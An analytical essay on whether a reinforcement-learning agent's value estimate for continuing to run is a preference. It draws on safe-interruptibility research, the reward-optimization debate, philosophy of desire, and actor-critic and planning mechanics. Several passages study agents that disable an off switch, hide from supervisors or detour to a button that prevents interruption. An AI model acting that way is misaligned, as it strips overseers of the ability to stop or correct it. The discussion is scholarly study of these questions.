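Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to any process that changes an agent's actions before they take effect. Whether a learning method adapts to these changes depends on which action its update uses, the one the agent chose or the one it was made to take. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, had suspected that Sarsa adapts because it learns the value of the policy it is following, while Q-learning can learn about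 a different one. But Langlois and Everitt show that Safe Sarsa and similar methods ignore the changes just as Q-learning does, even though they also learn about the agent's current policy.

Evolution strategies try out many policies and favour those that earn the most reward. They adapt to interference, so they can select policies that hide from supervisors or disable an off switch. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether methods that search directly for a policy could be made safe to interrupt. But an agent that ignores interference won't learn to avoid damage to its own motors.

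### Avoiding early shutdown and wanting a longer run

An agent can have a strong reason to avoid early shutdown without preferring a long run. Suppose a task takes five steps and gives a single reward of 10 on the fifth, after which the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of the starting state is 0.9⁴ × 10, or 6.56. Wasting one step would reduce it to 5.90, so the agent finishes as fast as it can. It gets no reward if the operators stop it after four steps, and no extra reward if they let it run for more than five.

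| Steps the operators allow | Return at 1 per step | Return for the five-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.44 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 6.56 |
| 6 | 4.69 | 6.56 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 6.56 |

An agent that earns 1 per step gains from every extra step, while the agent with the five-step task gains only from having enough time to finish. Yet the second agent's state just before its final step is worth 10, the same as running forever at 1 per step. So a high value for running doesn't by itself show whether an agent would choose a longer run.

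Behaviour can be misleading as well. If the agent with the five-step task faced a 50 per cent chance of shutdown before it finished, its starting state would be worth only 3.28. It would do better to take up to six extra steps to remove that risk, even though each step delays its reward.

Leike and colleagues built a small simulated world to test for this kind of behaviour, and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports its returns. The direct route to the goal takes 8 steps and returns 42, but it crosses a tile with a 50 per cent chance of freezing the agent. The route that detours to a button disabling the interruption takes 12 steps and returns 38. Even if a frozen agent got a return of 0, the direct route would average only 21. An agent that maximised its expected return would therefore press the button and run for four more steps, although each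 extra step reduces its return by 1.

An agent that finishes tasks quickly may still prefer a long run if more work will follow. If the five-step task restarted each time the agent finished it, and later rewards counted, the starting state would be worth about 16 instead of 6.56. Unless its designers had trained it to be neutral about run length, that agent would rush through every task and still prefer to keep running.

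## Whether a value estimate can be a preference

An agent that keeps running when it could stop prefers running in the everyday sense of the word. It is less clear whether its stored value estimate for running is a preference and, if so, whether that preference could be terminal. One argument is that calling it terminal is a confusion, because a value estimate is a forecast and a forecast cannot be a goal.

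### Forecasts and goals

A program learning tic-tac-toe might earn 1 for a win and 0 for a draw or a loss. Without discounting, the value of a position is then the probability that the program will win from there. If it has learned a value of 0.8 for a position with its own mark in the centre, it estimates an 80% chance of winning from that position. This does not show that the program wants a mark in the centre for its own sake.

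Such an estimate can be wrong. If the program meets a stronger opponent and wins only half its games from that position, an estimate of 0.8 is too high. Similarly, a value of 10 for running is accurate while each step earns a reward of 1, but too high once the reward stops. A terminal preference can't be wrong in this way. Someone who loves walking for its own sake isn't making a mistake if the walk leads nowhere.

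An estimate also depends on the policy it describes, so an agent could, without contradicting itself, store both the estimate of 10 for always continuing and the estimate of 0.91 for tossing a coin at every step.

Finally, an estimate is derived from reward. Textbooks treat rewards as primary and values as secondary, because without rewards there would be nothing for values to predict. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) says that the difference between reward and action value loosely corresponds to the difference between intrinsic and instrumental value. Her example is ordering an ice cream, which has a high action value because it leads to reward, but earns little reward itself because the ice cream hasn't arrived yet.

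These points make a good case against reading the 10 as the strength of a terminal preference, but they don't show that the agent has no such preference. Suppose an agent wanted to run for its own sake and counted each step as worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would calculate that always continuing was worth 10 and that tossing a coin was worth 0.91. Its totals would vary with its policy exactly as the forecasts do. The dependence on policy therefore shows that the 10 is a total, but not whether the agent is adding up predicted rewards or steps it values for their own sake.

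The derivation from reward has a similar gap. If reward marks what is intrinsically valuable, then whether running is intrinsically valuable depends on what the reward is for. If the designers give the agent a reward of 1 for each step it is switched on, running would be intrinsically valuable. If they instead give it a reward of 1 for each can it collects, and it collects one can per step, running would only be a means of getting cans. The agent receives the same rewards, learns the same value of 10 and behaves the same way in both cases.

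Aronowitz notes that a reward signal is only a number tied to a moment, so something else has to connect it to an object. In the simplest theory she considers, the environment makes the connection, and an agent values whatever is present when the reward arrives. On this theory, the can-collecting agent values both cans and running, since both are present at every reward. She later argues that the theory is incomplete, but it shows that the number alone does little to determine what an agent values.

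### Estimates that rank options

A natural objection to the confusion argument is that stored action values rank options and guide choices, as preferences do. An agent receives the reward only after it chooses, so it has to act on an estimate.

The most widely held theory of desire supports this objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the action-based theory holds that a desire is essentially a disposition to act. On this theory, Nora desires tea because she is disposed to get herself some. She may also enjoy the thought of tea, but that is a side effect. An agent disposed to continue would therefore desire to continue, even if its disposition consists entirely of comparing two forecasts and taking the larger one.

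The objection refutes the claim that an estimate can't be a preference of any kind. But instrumental preferences also rank options and guide choices. The man looking for penicillin ranks giving it to his sister above withholding it, and he acts on that ranking. The agent's choice therefore shows that it prefers to continue, but not why it has that preference.

The preference also doesn't depend on the value being high, because only the gap between the values of continuing and stopping affects the choice. Some agents don't act even on that gap, because an actor with its own policy selects their actions.

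Philosophers have also questioned whether a disposition is enough for a desire. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) recounts Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from this and can't give a reason for it. Quinn thinks it would be odd to say that he wants radios to be on. An agent with frozen weights that keeps pressing "continue" after the reward has gone looks much like this man.

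The comparison with Quinn's radio man fits less well during training, because the agent does receive a reward for each step. Pober briefly considers a version of the man whose reward system responds whenever he turns on a radio, with nothing else about him changed, but leaves that case for another paper. This version is closer to the continue-or-stop agent than Quinn's original is, and intuitions about it are much less firm.

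### Whether the agent wants reward instead

*Reward is not the optimization target* gives reasons to doubt that the agent wants reward, even if one accepts the confusion argument. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because rewards in training strengthen the computations that led to them.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens routines such as grabbing trash that appears in the centre of the robot's view. The robot may later discover that the button changes its behaviour, but this doesn't give it a reason to press the button, because thoughts about the button played no part in the routines that training strengthened. Turner adds that if the training took place in a blue room, expecting the robot to care about the button would make no more sense than expecting it to care about blue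 walls.

Turner thinks we can't infer that training will produce agents that want reward just because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. The same reasoning would imply that people mainly want to pass on their genes, since evolution selected them for that, yet most people's goals are quite different. Selection for reward is also equally selection for whatever always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek red objects as strongly as agents that seek reward.

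In the continue-or-stop example, running always accompanies reward, so by Turner's reasoning, training favours a goal of running as much as a goal of reward. His argument doesn't show that the agent wants to run, but it means we can't rule out a terminal preference for running by claiming that reward is the real goal.

The example is also an awkward case for Turner's main claim. He acknowledges that methods such as value iteration, which repeatedly updates a table of values from the values of neighbouring states, can guarantee that an agent will pursue reward. If an extremely rewarding drug lay on the other side of the world, its value would spread back through the table until the agent set off to get it. He dismisses these guarantees for real agents, which can't safely try everything. But an agent with one running state and two actions can try everything in a few steps. If it keeps exploring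 and learning, and the reward for stopping becomes 20, it will end up stopping.

Turner's definition of a "reward optimizer" is behavioural and doesn't require the agent to represent reward. If running counts as the task, the agent that learns to stop for a reward of 20 comes close to meeting the definition, because it gives up running for reward. If its designers had stopped it from learning before the reward changed, it would have kept running and missed the 20. Both agents could have had the same stored value of 10 when the reward changed.

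Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed with Turner in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He expects a policy that chooses whatever seems likely to lead to reward to outperform one that tries to complete the task, so training should favour the reward-seeking policy over time. He thinks incomplete exploration would produce an agent that cared about the task instead only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an AI trained on human ratings, which could almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater would like.

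The continue-or-stop example shows the strength of this reply, even if stopping is only rarely the better choice. Suppose that on one run in 100 a light comes on at the start, and stopping then earns 20. An agent that always continues has an average return of 10, while one that continues unless it sees the light averages 10.1, so training would slightly favour the second agent. A plain preference for running would lower the agent's average return, and enough training should weaken that preference.

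But the agent that stops at the light may only have learned a rule about lights. Any finite set of training cases fits some rule that doesn't involve reward. As the mismatches become more numerous and varied, "do whatever leads to reward" becomes a simpler explanation than a long list of exceptions, which makes Christiano's position more plausible. There is little reason to prefer that position when there are only two actions and one light.

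Steve Byrnes took a middle position. He thinks that if reward and task completion go together in an agent's early experience, the agent might come to want either one or both. An agent that understood its situation could then avoid experiences that would change what it wanted, much as a person might avoid addictive drugs. An agent that had come to want to keep running might refuse to try stopping, and so never discover that stopping gave a reward of 20. Byrnes would weaken Turner's claim to say that such agents won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

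Turner accepts that some people care about reward for its own sake, and says in a footnote that most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure. He doesn't claim to know how pleasure relates to reward signals in the brain, but the footnote still makes it harder to use people as a clear example of agents that want only the things that once brought them reward.

Part of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "goal". A goal can be a target state, which the agent's actions are directed at, or a success metric, the quantity used to judge how good states are. In the continue-or-stop example, running is the target state and reward is the success metric. A learning agent still needs the metric. To decide whether to try stopping, it has to weigh the reward it would lose against what it might discover. A frozen agent keeps its target but no longer uses reward to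 revise it.

Given this distinction, we can agree with Turner that trained agents needn't aim at reward and still say that learning optimises reward. *Pleasure and Desire*, a summary of part of a book on the mind, makes a related distinction in human psychology between affective desires and goal states, which it says many philosophers conflate. But a target state such as running isn't necessarily terminal. A planner can have both terminal and instrumental targets, and it can acquire both by optimising the same metric.

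### Subgoals that outlast their goals

The confusion argument also relies on where the estimate came from. The agent learned to value running because running led to reward, so it supposedly values running as a means to reward. But an agent can come to value a means for its own sake. For example, someone might start a business to make money and still want to run it after making more than they could ever spend. Pober notes that an agent can come to intrinsically desire something that began as a sign of reward.

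Aronowitz describes a less obvious way an old purpose can survive. Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer believes she should keep meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, and she still counts days from sunset. Someone who asked "spicy or not spicy?" instead might choose a different lunch. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent. She values a secular life, but part of her old way of life survives in how she divides up her options.

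If this can happen, how the agent learned a value doesn't determine what that value is now. The agent may have learned the 10 purely as a forecast and later come to treat running as an end. Deciding whether it has done so requires a criterion for telling an end from a means.

A preference is usually classed as instrumental if it depends on a belief, as the man's wish to give his sister penicillin did, and as terminal if it doesn't. This criterion gives odd results for cached values. The cached value of 10 looks terminal at first, because news can't change it, but looks instrumental later if unrewarded steps lower it.

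The criterion fits agents that can plan. A planner can represent running, the reward that running brings and the link between them, and can stop believing in the link when it turns out to be false. An agent that stores only one number for each action has no separate belief about the link to give up. That number is a total, and the agent doesn't record which part of the situation it was for. "Instrumental" may therefore fit this agent no better than "terminal" does. This is a serious difficulty for the confusion argument, which assumes that a value learned as a forecast must be instrumental.

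### Direction of fit

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* explains that beliefs function to represent the world accurately, while desires function to make the world fit the mind. If it rains, someone who believed it would be sunny should change their belief, but someone who wanted sun need not change their desire.

A value estimate seems to have both directions of fit. The agent adjusts the estimate to match the rewards it receives, as it would a belief, and also uses it to choose actions that keep the agent in the running state, as it would a desire.

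The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, whose work Pober discusses, argue that a prediction cannot be a desire because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. This is a more general version of the first part of the confusion argument. Pober replies with a distinction from Bence Nanay between what a mental state represents and how its owner uses it. A person can both believe and desire that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. The belief and the desire have the same content, which would be true under the same conditions. If the morning is grey, the person should give up the belief, but the desire would give them a reason to use a weather machine if they had one.

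If Pober is right, an estimate can be true or false and still be a desire. His example doesn't fit the agent neatly, however. The person in it both expects and wants the sunshine. The agent estimates that a return of 10 will follow, but it doesn't in general try to make its estimates come true. It estimates a return of 0 for stopping, for instance, and makes no effort to get a return of 0. It picks the action with the higher estimate. The estimate works as a measure of how good an option is, which is different from a desire for whatever the estimate describes.

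Once the agent is frozen, its value estimate affects only its actions. If direction of fit depended solely on a state's current effects, switching off learning would turn a forecast into a desire. On the PhilPapers definition, direction of fit depends on a state's function. A frozen estimate could therefore still be a forecast that has gone wrong, just as a stopped clock is still a device for telling the time. On this view, deciding whether the estimate is a forecast or a desire requires knowing its function as well as observing its effects.

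### Theories that define desire by reward

Arpaly and Schroeder think that to desire something is for it to be an object of the brain's reward system. According to a review of their book *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they think neither a push to act nor a feeling of pleasure is essential to desire. Pober says they use "reward" in a technical sense, for anything that triggers a particular kind of learning.

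In the continue-or-stop example, the agent would desire whatever its designers reward, which is running itself in one version and cans in the other. If the designers cut the reward to 0, the agent would lose the desire at once, but its old estimate would keep it running for some time. During that time, it would be motivated to run without desiring anything that running brought. The theory was written for brains, where the reward system is inside the animal. Applying it to software means deciding whether a reward function that programmers can edit belongs to the agent.

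Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder have chosen the wrong ones. In his simplified description, the system continually computes the reward an animal is receiving and the reward it expects, then learns from the difference. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the computation of received reward, whereas Pober identifies them with the computation of expected reward.

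Pober illustrates the difference with two characters. Marge expects to hate frog legs, tries them to be polite and loves them. Homer remembers loving a chocolate bar as a child, buys one with his mouth watering and finds it far too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer didn't want the chocolate bar. They can explain this by saying that each had a false belief. Marge, for example, might have wanted anything that tasted like chicken without knowing that frog legs did. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer did want the chocolate and that Marge began to want frog legs only after she first tasted them.

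The continue-or-stop agent resembles Marge when the reward for stopping is 20 but the agent has never tried it. It resembles Homer if the stored value is still 10 after the reward for running has disappeared.

Pober's main argument, which doesn't depend on these intuitions, is that a desire moves an agent to get something, so it has to be active before the agent has it. A response to received reward comes too late. In an experiment he describes, monkeys got apple juice for pressing the left of two levers when a light blinked. At first their dopamine system responded when the juice arrived. Once they had learned the task, it responded to the light instead, before they had done anything to get the juice. However, Pober notes that some neuroscientists dispute whether these brain circuits compute reward.

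The two theories can also disagree about how strong a desire is. Suppose the designers cut the reward for running to 0.1 per step, which makes always continuing worth 1. The agent's stored value for continuing is still 10, and it has correctly learned that stopping now earns 5. It will keep running until its estimate falls below 5. Arpaly and Schroeder describe addiction in similar terms. Drugs make the reward system overestimate how rewarding they will be, so the addict's motivation is out of proportion to the desire, which makes the addict less to blame. Pober thinks the expectation, including any overestimate, is the desire, so on his view this argument for leniency fails, although he allows that there may be others.

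Of these theories, Pober's is the most favourable to the idea that a reward forecast can be a desire. But even on his theory, a high value for running wouldn't establish an intrinsic desire to run, because he distinguishes what is directly rewarding from the cues that predict it. He treats the monkeys' response to the light as part of a desire for juice, and doesn't say that they desired the light. Similarly, if running predicts cans and the cans are what is rewarding, the agent's response to running would be part of a desire for cans. The desire would be for running only if running were itself directly rewarding, and the value of 10 is the same in both cases.

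### How an agent divides its situations

So far the agent has had a single running state because the designers chose to describe its world that way. Suppose the agent spends half its training steps in a workshop, where each step earns 1, and the other half in an empty room, where each step earns 0. It never moves between them during a run and always continues. If it can't tell the two places apart, its estimate for running will settle around 5, but if it can, it will learn a value of 10 for the workshop and 0 for the empty room.

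| Agent | Value of running in the workshop | Value of running in the empty room | Choice in the empty room if stopping earns 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats both places as one state | 5 | 5 | Continue |
| Treats them as separate states | 10 | 0 | Stop |

The two agents received the same rewards and differ only in how they divide their situations into categories. Yet an observer who saw both in the empty room after training might think the first was more attached to running. Anyone who speaks of "the value of running" assumes that running is one of the categories the agent uses.

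Aronowitz argues that such divisions are part of what people value. They come partly from language, culture and past commitments, so they contain information about a person's values that current rewards don't. She makes an exception for some artificial agents, such as a maze-solving agent whose designer fixes the reward and then picks the most useful way to represent the maze. That representation reflects only the reward. The continue-or-stop agent seems to belong in this group.

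An agent that had learned its own categories over many tasks might be more like Masha. It could keep treating "on or off?" as an important question after the rewards that made the question useful were gone. On Aronowitz's account, such an agent might be ambivalent about running even if its explicit value estimate had fallen to 0, so a low estimate would be no more conclusive than a high one.

### What choices reveal

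Economists often avoid questions about mental states by using revealed preference, which infers preferences from choices. If an agent could have stopped but continued, it has revealed a preference for continuing. The method works equally well for people, companies and computer programs, and requires no theory of what a value estimate is.

The approach requires a description of the options. Aronowitz cites Johanna Thoma's argument that revealed preference theory takes for granted what the agent sees itself as choosing between. In one of Aronowitz's examples, Hamza cares about birds and always picks the option he thinks will help them most. When he buys windows, he compares single with double panes and chooses double, which are slightly safer for birds. He knows a visible coating matters much more, but he doesn't think to compare windows by coating. An observer who sorted the windows that way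 might wrongly conclude that he didn't care about birds.

An observer of the continue-or-stop agent could make a similar mistake by describing its options as staying alive and dying. Even with a neutral description, the agent might choose to continue because it wants to run, wants cans, wants reward or is acting from habit. An observer can't tell from revealed preference whether the preference for continuing is terminal unless the agent also faces choices in which these possibilities would lead to different behavior.

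The accounts disagree most about an agent that keeps running after the reward has gone and learning has been switched off:

| Account | What it implies about this agent |
|---|---|
| Action-based theory | It desires to continue, because it is disposed to |
| Direction of fit | It has a desire if current effects decide the matter, and an uncorrected forecast if function does |
| Arpaly and Schroeder's reward theory | It has no desire, because nothing triggers learning any more |
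| Pober's revised theory | It may still desire what it expects to be rewarding, if an error signal counts when no learning follows |
| Aronowitz's account | It may have values in how it divides its situations as well as in its rewards |
| Target states and success metrics | Running is still its target, but reward no longer revises it |
| Revealed preference | It prefers continuing to stopping |

Several of these accounts allow that the agent has a preference or a desire, so we can't rule out that a value estimate could be one. But none of them implies that the preference is terminal just because the stored value is high. An agent can learn the same value of 10 whether running is itself rewarded or is only the state in which rewards arrive, so a high value doesn't show that the preference is terminal.

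The agent may still have a terminal preference for running. Designers might have built one in, or running might have changed from a means to an end during training. The size of the estimate isn't evidence of this preference, because a planner that had it could also have predicted a return of 10 while the reward lasted. Evidence could come from a planner choosing to run even though it correctly expected no further reward.

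## How value estimates steer action

An agent may keep running long after running stops earning reward, and how long depends on how its stored values affect its choices. Some agents simply take the action with the highest stored value. In others, a critic's estimates train a separate actor, which then chooses actions without using them. Still others plan ahead and use a stored estimate for the value of everything after the plan ends.

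Suppose an agent of each design has learned a value of 10 for running in the continue-or-stop example, and the designers have since cut the reward for continuing from 1 to 0. The discount factor is still 0.9. All three agents have the same outdated estimate, but they don't all behave the same way.

### Taking the action with the highest value

A greedy agent takes the action with the highest stored value. Suppose it has learned that stopping now earns 5, but its stored value for continuing is 10, so it continues. But it should stop at once, because continuing forever is worth 0 and continuing for one step before stopping is worth only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

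If the agent keeps learning at the earlier rate of 0.5, its estimate drops below 5 at the 14th unrewarded update, and the agent switches to stopping. The delay makes stopping less valuable, since a reward of 5 that arrives 14 steps late is worth only 1.14 at the first step. If learning is turned off, the agent never switches to stopping.

A greedy agent responds only to the order of the values, so it continues as reliably with an estimate barely above 5 as with one of 10. The estimate falls smoothly throughout, but the agent's behaviour stays the same for 14 steps and then changes all at once. An observer might easily mistake this for stubbornness followed by a change of mind.

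Other agents choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the values. Under the common softmax rule, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. With values of 10 for running and 5 for stopping, a frozen agent would have a 0.67 per cent chance of stopping at each step and would run for about 150 steps on average. If the value of stopping were 0, the average would be about 22,000 steps. A higher estimate for running does therefore make such an agent run longer on average. But the frozen agent eventually stops by chance, without having learned anything about the missing reward.

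### Training an actor with a critic

An actor doesn't look up values when it acts. The critic's estimates affect it during training, through the advantage, which is the action value minus the state value:

A(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s)

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The simplest estimate of the advantage is the prediction error from temporal-difference learning, δₜ. It equals the reward plus the discounted value estimate for the next state, minus the value estimate for the current one.

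To isolate the critic's error, suppose that stopping earns 0. Both actions are then worth 0, so their true advantages are 0 and training should favour neither. But the critic still estimates the value of running as 10. Continuing therefore has an estimated advantage of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, while stopping has one of 0 + 0 − 10 = −10.

Both scores are negative, but the two actions can't both become less likely, because their probabilities add up to 1. The difference between the scores determines which action becomes more likely. If a softmax actor continues with probability p, the average push toward continuing is p(1 − p) times that difference, or 2.25 when p is 0.5. The critic's error therefore trains the actor to continue, even though continuing earns no reward.

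This happens because continuing returns the agent to the running state, so the critic's inflated estimate of 10 appears on both sides of the subtraction and nearly cancels. When the agent stops, the estimate is still subtracted, but nothing offsets it.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, reduce this dependence on the critic by adding in the prediction errors from later steps:

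Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how much the later errors count. At 0, only the first error counts. At 1, the critic's estimates for all later states cancel out, leaving the return the agent received minus the critic's estimate for the starting state.

Suppose the agent continues and then runs for a long time. Every prediction error on that run is −1, so continuing scores −1/(1 − 0.9λ). Stopping ends the run after a single error of −10, so it scores −10 for any λ.

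| λ | Score for continuing | Score for stopping | Difference in favour of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | −1.82 | −10 | 8.18 |
| 0.95 | −6.90 | −10 | 3.10 |
| 0.99 | −9.17 | −10 | 0.83 |
| 1 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

At a λ of 1 the critic is just as wrong, but it lowers both scores by the same 10, so the bias vanishes. Schulman and colleagues show that, in general, an inaccurate critic can bias the direction in which the actor learns when λ is below 1, but not when λ is 1. They also explain this using the earlier result that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward leaves the best policies unchanged. A prediction error is a reward adjusted in this way, with the critic's estimate as Φ. At a λ of 1 the agent discounts the adjusted rewards at the original rate, so the earlier result applies. At a lower λ it discounts them more steeply, so a distant adjustment no longer fully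 offsets a nearby one.

Designers rarely set λ to 1, because the returns of whole runs are noisy and the actor then needs far more data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives 0.95 as a common starting point. In simulated control tasks, *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) found that agents with a high λ improved more slowly at first than agents with a low λ but performed better in the end. In the continue-or-stop example, the outdated critic influences the actor about a third as strongly at a λ of 0.95 as at a λ of 0.

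Even a λ of 1 removes the bias only if the calculation includes all rewards up to the end of the run. Many training programs collect experience in batches of fixed length and use the critic's estimate for rewards after the batch ends. If a batch ends five steps after the agent continues, the score for continuing is −10 + 0.9⁵ × 10, or about −4.10, and the difference in favour of continuing rises back to 5.90.

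The score for stopping also depends on how the program records the ending. The formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes a flag that removes the next state's value once an episode is over. If the programmers treated the stop as a training timeout and left the flag off, stopping and continuing would both score −1 at a λ of 0, and the critic's error would favour neither action.

The choice of λ can reverse what the actor learns. If stopping earns 5, as it did for the greedy agent, it scores 5 − 10 = −5. At a λ of 0, continuing scores −1 and the actor learns to continue. At 0.95, continuing scores −6.90 and the actor learns to stop, even though the critic still values running at 10. For an agent with a long run ahead, the switch comes at a λ of about 0.89. Two actors trained with the same rewards and critics but different values of λ could therefore learn opposite habits, so we can't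 predict an actor's habit from the critic's estimate alone.

### A habit without a critic

So far the critic's estimate has stayed at 10. If the critic keeps learning, its estimate shrinks, and so does its effect on the actor. Once the estimate is close to 0, both actions score about 0 if stopping earns nothing. The scores then no longer train the actor to continue, but they don't train it to stop either, so the actor keeps whatever tendency to continue it acquired before then.

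The designers could also delete the critic when training ends, since the actor doesn't need it to choose actions. An actor that continued 99 per cent of the time would still do so. The agent would no longer contain the estimate of 10, so there would be no forecast to correct. It would count as intrinsically motivated in the behavioural sense, though only a habit would explain its behaviour.

Deleting the critic is less clean when it shares a network with the actor. Shared weights let each use features the other has learned, but training one can interfere with the other. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a method meant to keep the benefit without the interference. It trains the actor and critic in separate networks, but periodically pauses to train the actor's network to predict returns as well, through an extra output used only for this. During these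 pauses, a penalty keeps the actor's choices close to what they were.

This method needed less experience to learn than PPO, a standard actor–critic algorithm, in nearly all of the 16 video games in Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. Cobbe and colleagues attribute much of the gain in these games to the features that the actor's network learns by predicting returns. Designers could delete both the critic and the extra output from the finished agent, but those features would remain in the actor. A new output trained on them might recover a good estimate of the value of running. That would show that the actor contained the information, but not that it used it to decide whether to continue.

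### When actor and critic disagree

The actor and the critic need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) illustrates this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. To choose well, the actor only has to distinguish parts it should accept from parts it should reject. The critic has to predict the total reward still to come, so it also benefits from knowing which production run this is and how many parts are left.

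When a PPO agent trained on Procgen used separate actor and critic networks instead of a shared one, the critic's features carried 35 per cent more information about which training level the agent was in and 48 per cent less about which action it had just taken. The actor's features carried 20 per cent less information about the level and 23 per cent more about the action. Information about state values rose in both networks, by 37 per cent in the actor and 41 per cent in the critic, so separating them doesn't remove information about value from the actor.

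Garcin and colleagues also found that the critic affects what experience the agent collects, because it influences the actor's updates and the actor's choices determine the data both train on next. Some changes to the critic's training made its predictions more accurate but kept the actor from reaching the best policy.

In an earlier experiment, an actor and a critic responded to different things in the same scene. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a Procgen game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10 and ended the level, and everything else earned 0. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of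 the level.

They then tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. So far, both the critic and the actor seemed to respond to the end of the level rather than the coin.

To separate moving right from reaching the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. An actor that followed those values would have stayed there, or gone back after passing through. Instead, in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. The actor had learned to move right even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

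Training had not forced the policy to match the critic's estimates. The agent had never been beyond the wall, so moving right and moving to the wall had always required the same actions. The experiment then tested the networks in new situations without further learning. If learning had continued, the disagreement might not have lasted, because each step away from the wall would have lowered the critic's estimate and given moving right a negative score.

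Later work has mostly examined the behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the CoinRun result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level let the agent find them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had seen a large improvement when only 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent again ran past the coin. Another agent, which kept learning on the changed levels without reward information, reportedly went for it.

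*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents trained on randomly varied grid-world levels could still pursue the wrong goal. Training methods that concentrate on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score were more robust, though not completely reliable. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared more than 100 ways of training an agent, testing each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and proposed a method for predicting an agent's behaviour from its training.

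The passable wall example is a reason not to infer the actor's motives from the critic's value estimates in an agent that can stop. Those estimates may not match what the actor is disposed to do. A critic might value running at 10 while the actor stops whenever it sees an unfamiliar screen, or it might correctly lower its estimate to 0 while the actor keeps choosing "continue".

### Planning with an estimate at the end

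A planning agent uses a model of its world to predict the results of its actions. Suppose the model is accurate, so the agent predicts that continuing earns 0 and stopping earns 5. It can't look ahead forever, so it plans a fixed number of steps and then adds its stored value for the state it expects to be in. If that state is running, the stored value is still 10.

A plan to continue for d steps is therefore worth 0.9ᵈ × 10. Plans that continue for a while and then stop are worth at most 4.5, so the agent only has to choose between continuing throughout and stopping now.

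| Steps planned | Value of continuing throughout | Value of stopping now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 5 | Continue |
| 3 | 7.29 | 5 | Continue |
| 6 | 5.31 | 5 | Continue |
| 7 | 4.78 | 5 | Stop |
| 20 | 1.22 | 5 | Stop |

Planners of this kind usually carry out only the first action of a plan and then plan again. If the agent plans six steps ahead and its stored value is frozen, then after each step it is in the same running state, makes the same calculation and continues. It never stops, and the reward it expects always begins seven steps away.

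This agent keeps running because it still predicts reward, having only partly learned that the reward is gone. Its model predicts no reward for the next six steps, but its stored value predicts plenty from the seventh step on. Someone who inspected only the model would wrongly conclude that the agent expected nothing from running, and might take the running as good evidence of a terminal preference.

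The agent could remove this contradiction without new experience. If it stored the result of its first search, 5.31, as its new value for running, the next search would give 0.9⁶ × 5.31, or about 2.82, and the agent would stop. If it instead learned only from real steps, with a learning rate of 0.5, its stored value would fall to 9.03 after two updates. A six-step plan to continue would then be worth 4.80, so the agent would stop 12 updates earlier than the greedy agent.

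AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, combines search with learned values in much the same way. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its successor, MuZero, which doesn't need the rules of the game because it learns a model that predicts rewards, values and likely actions. MuZero imagines one sequence of actions at a time, and for each it adds the discounted predicted rewards to the discounted value estimate for the last imagined state. This is the calculation in the table, except that MuZero searches some sequences more deeply than others.

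MuZero's settings for Atari games give a lot of weight to the value estimate at the end of each sequence it searches. It runs 50 simulations for each decision, and each adds one new state to the search, so no sequence can be longer than 50 steps. With a discount factor of 0.997, the estimate keeps 86 per cent of its weight even at that depth.

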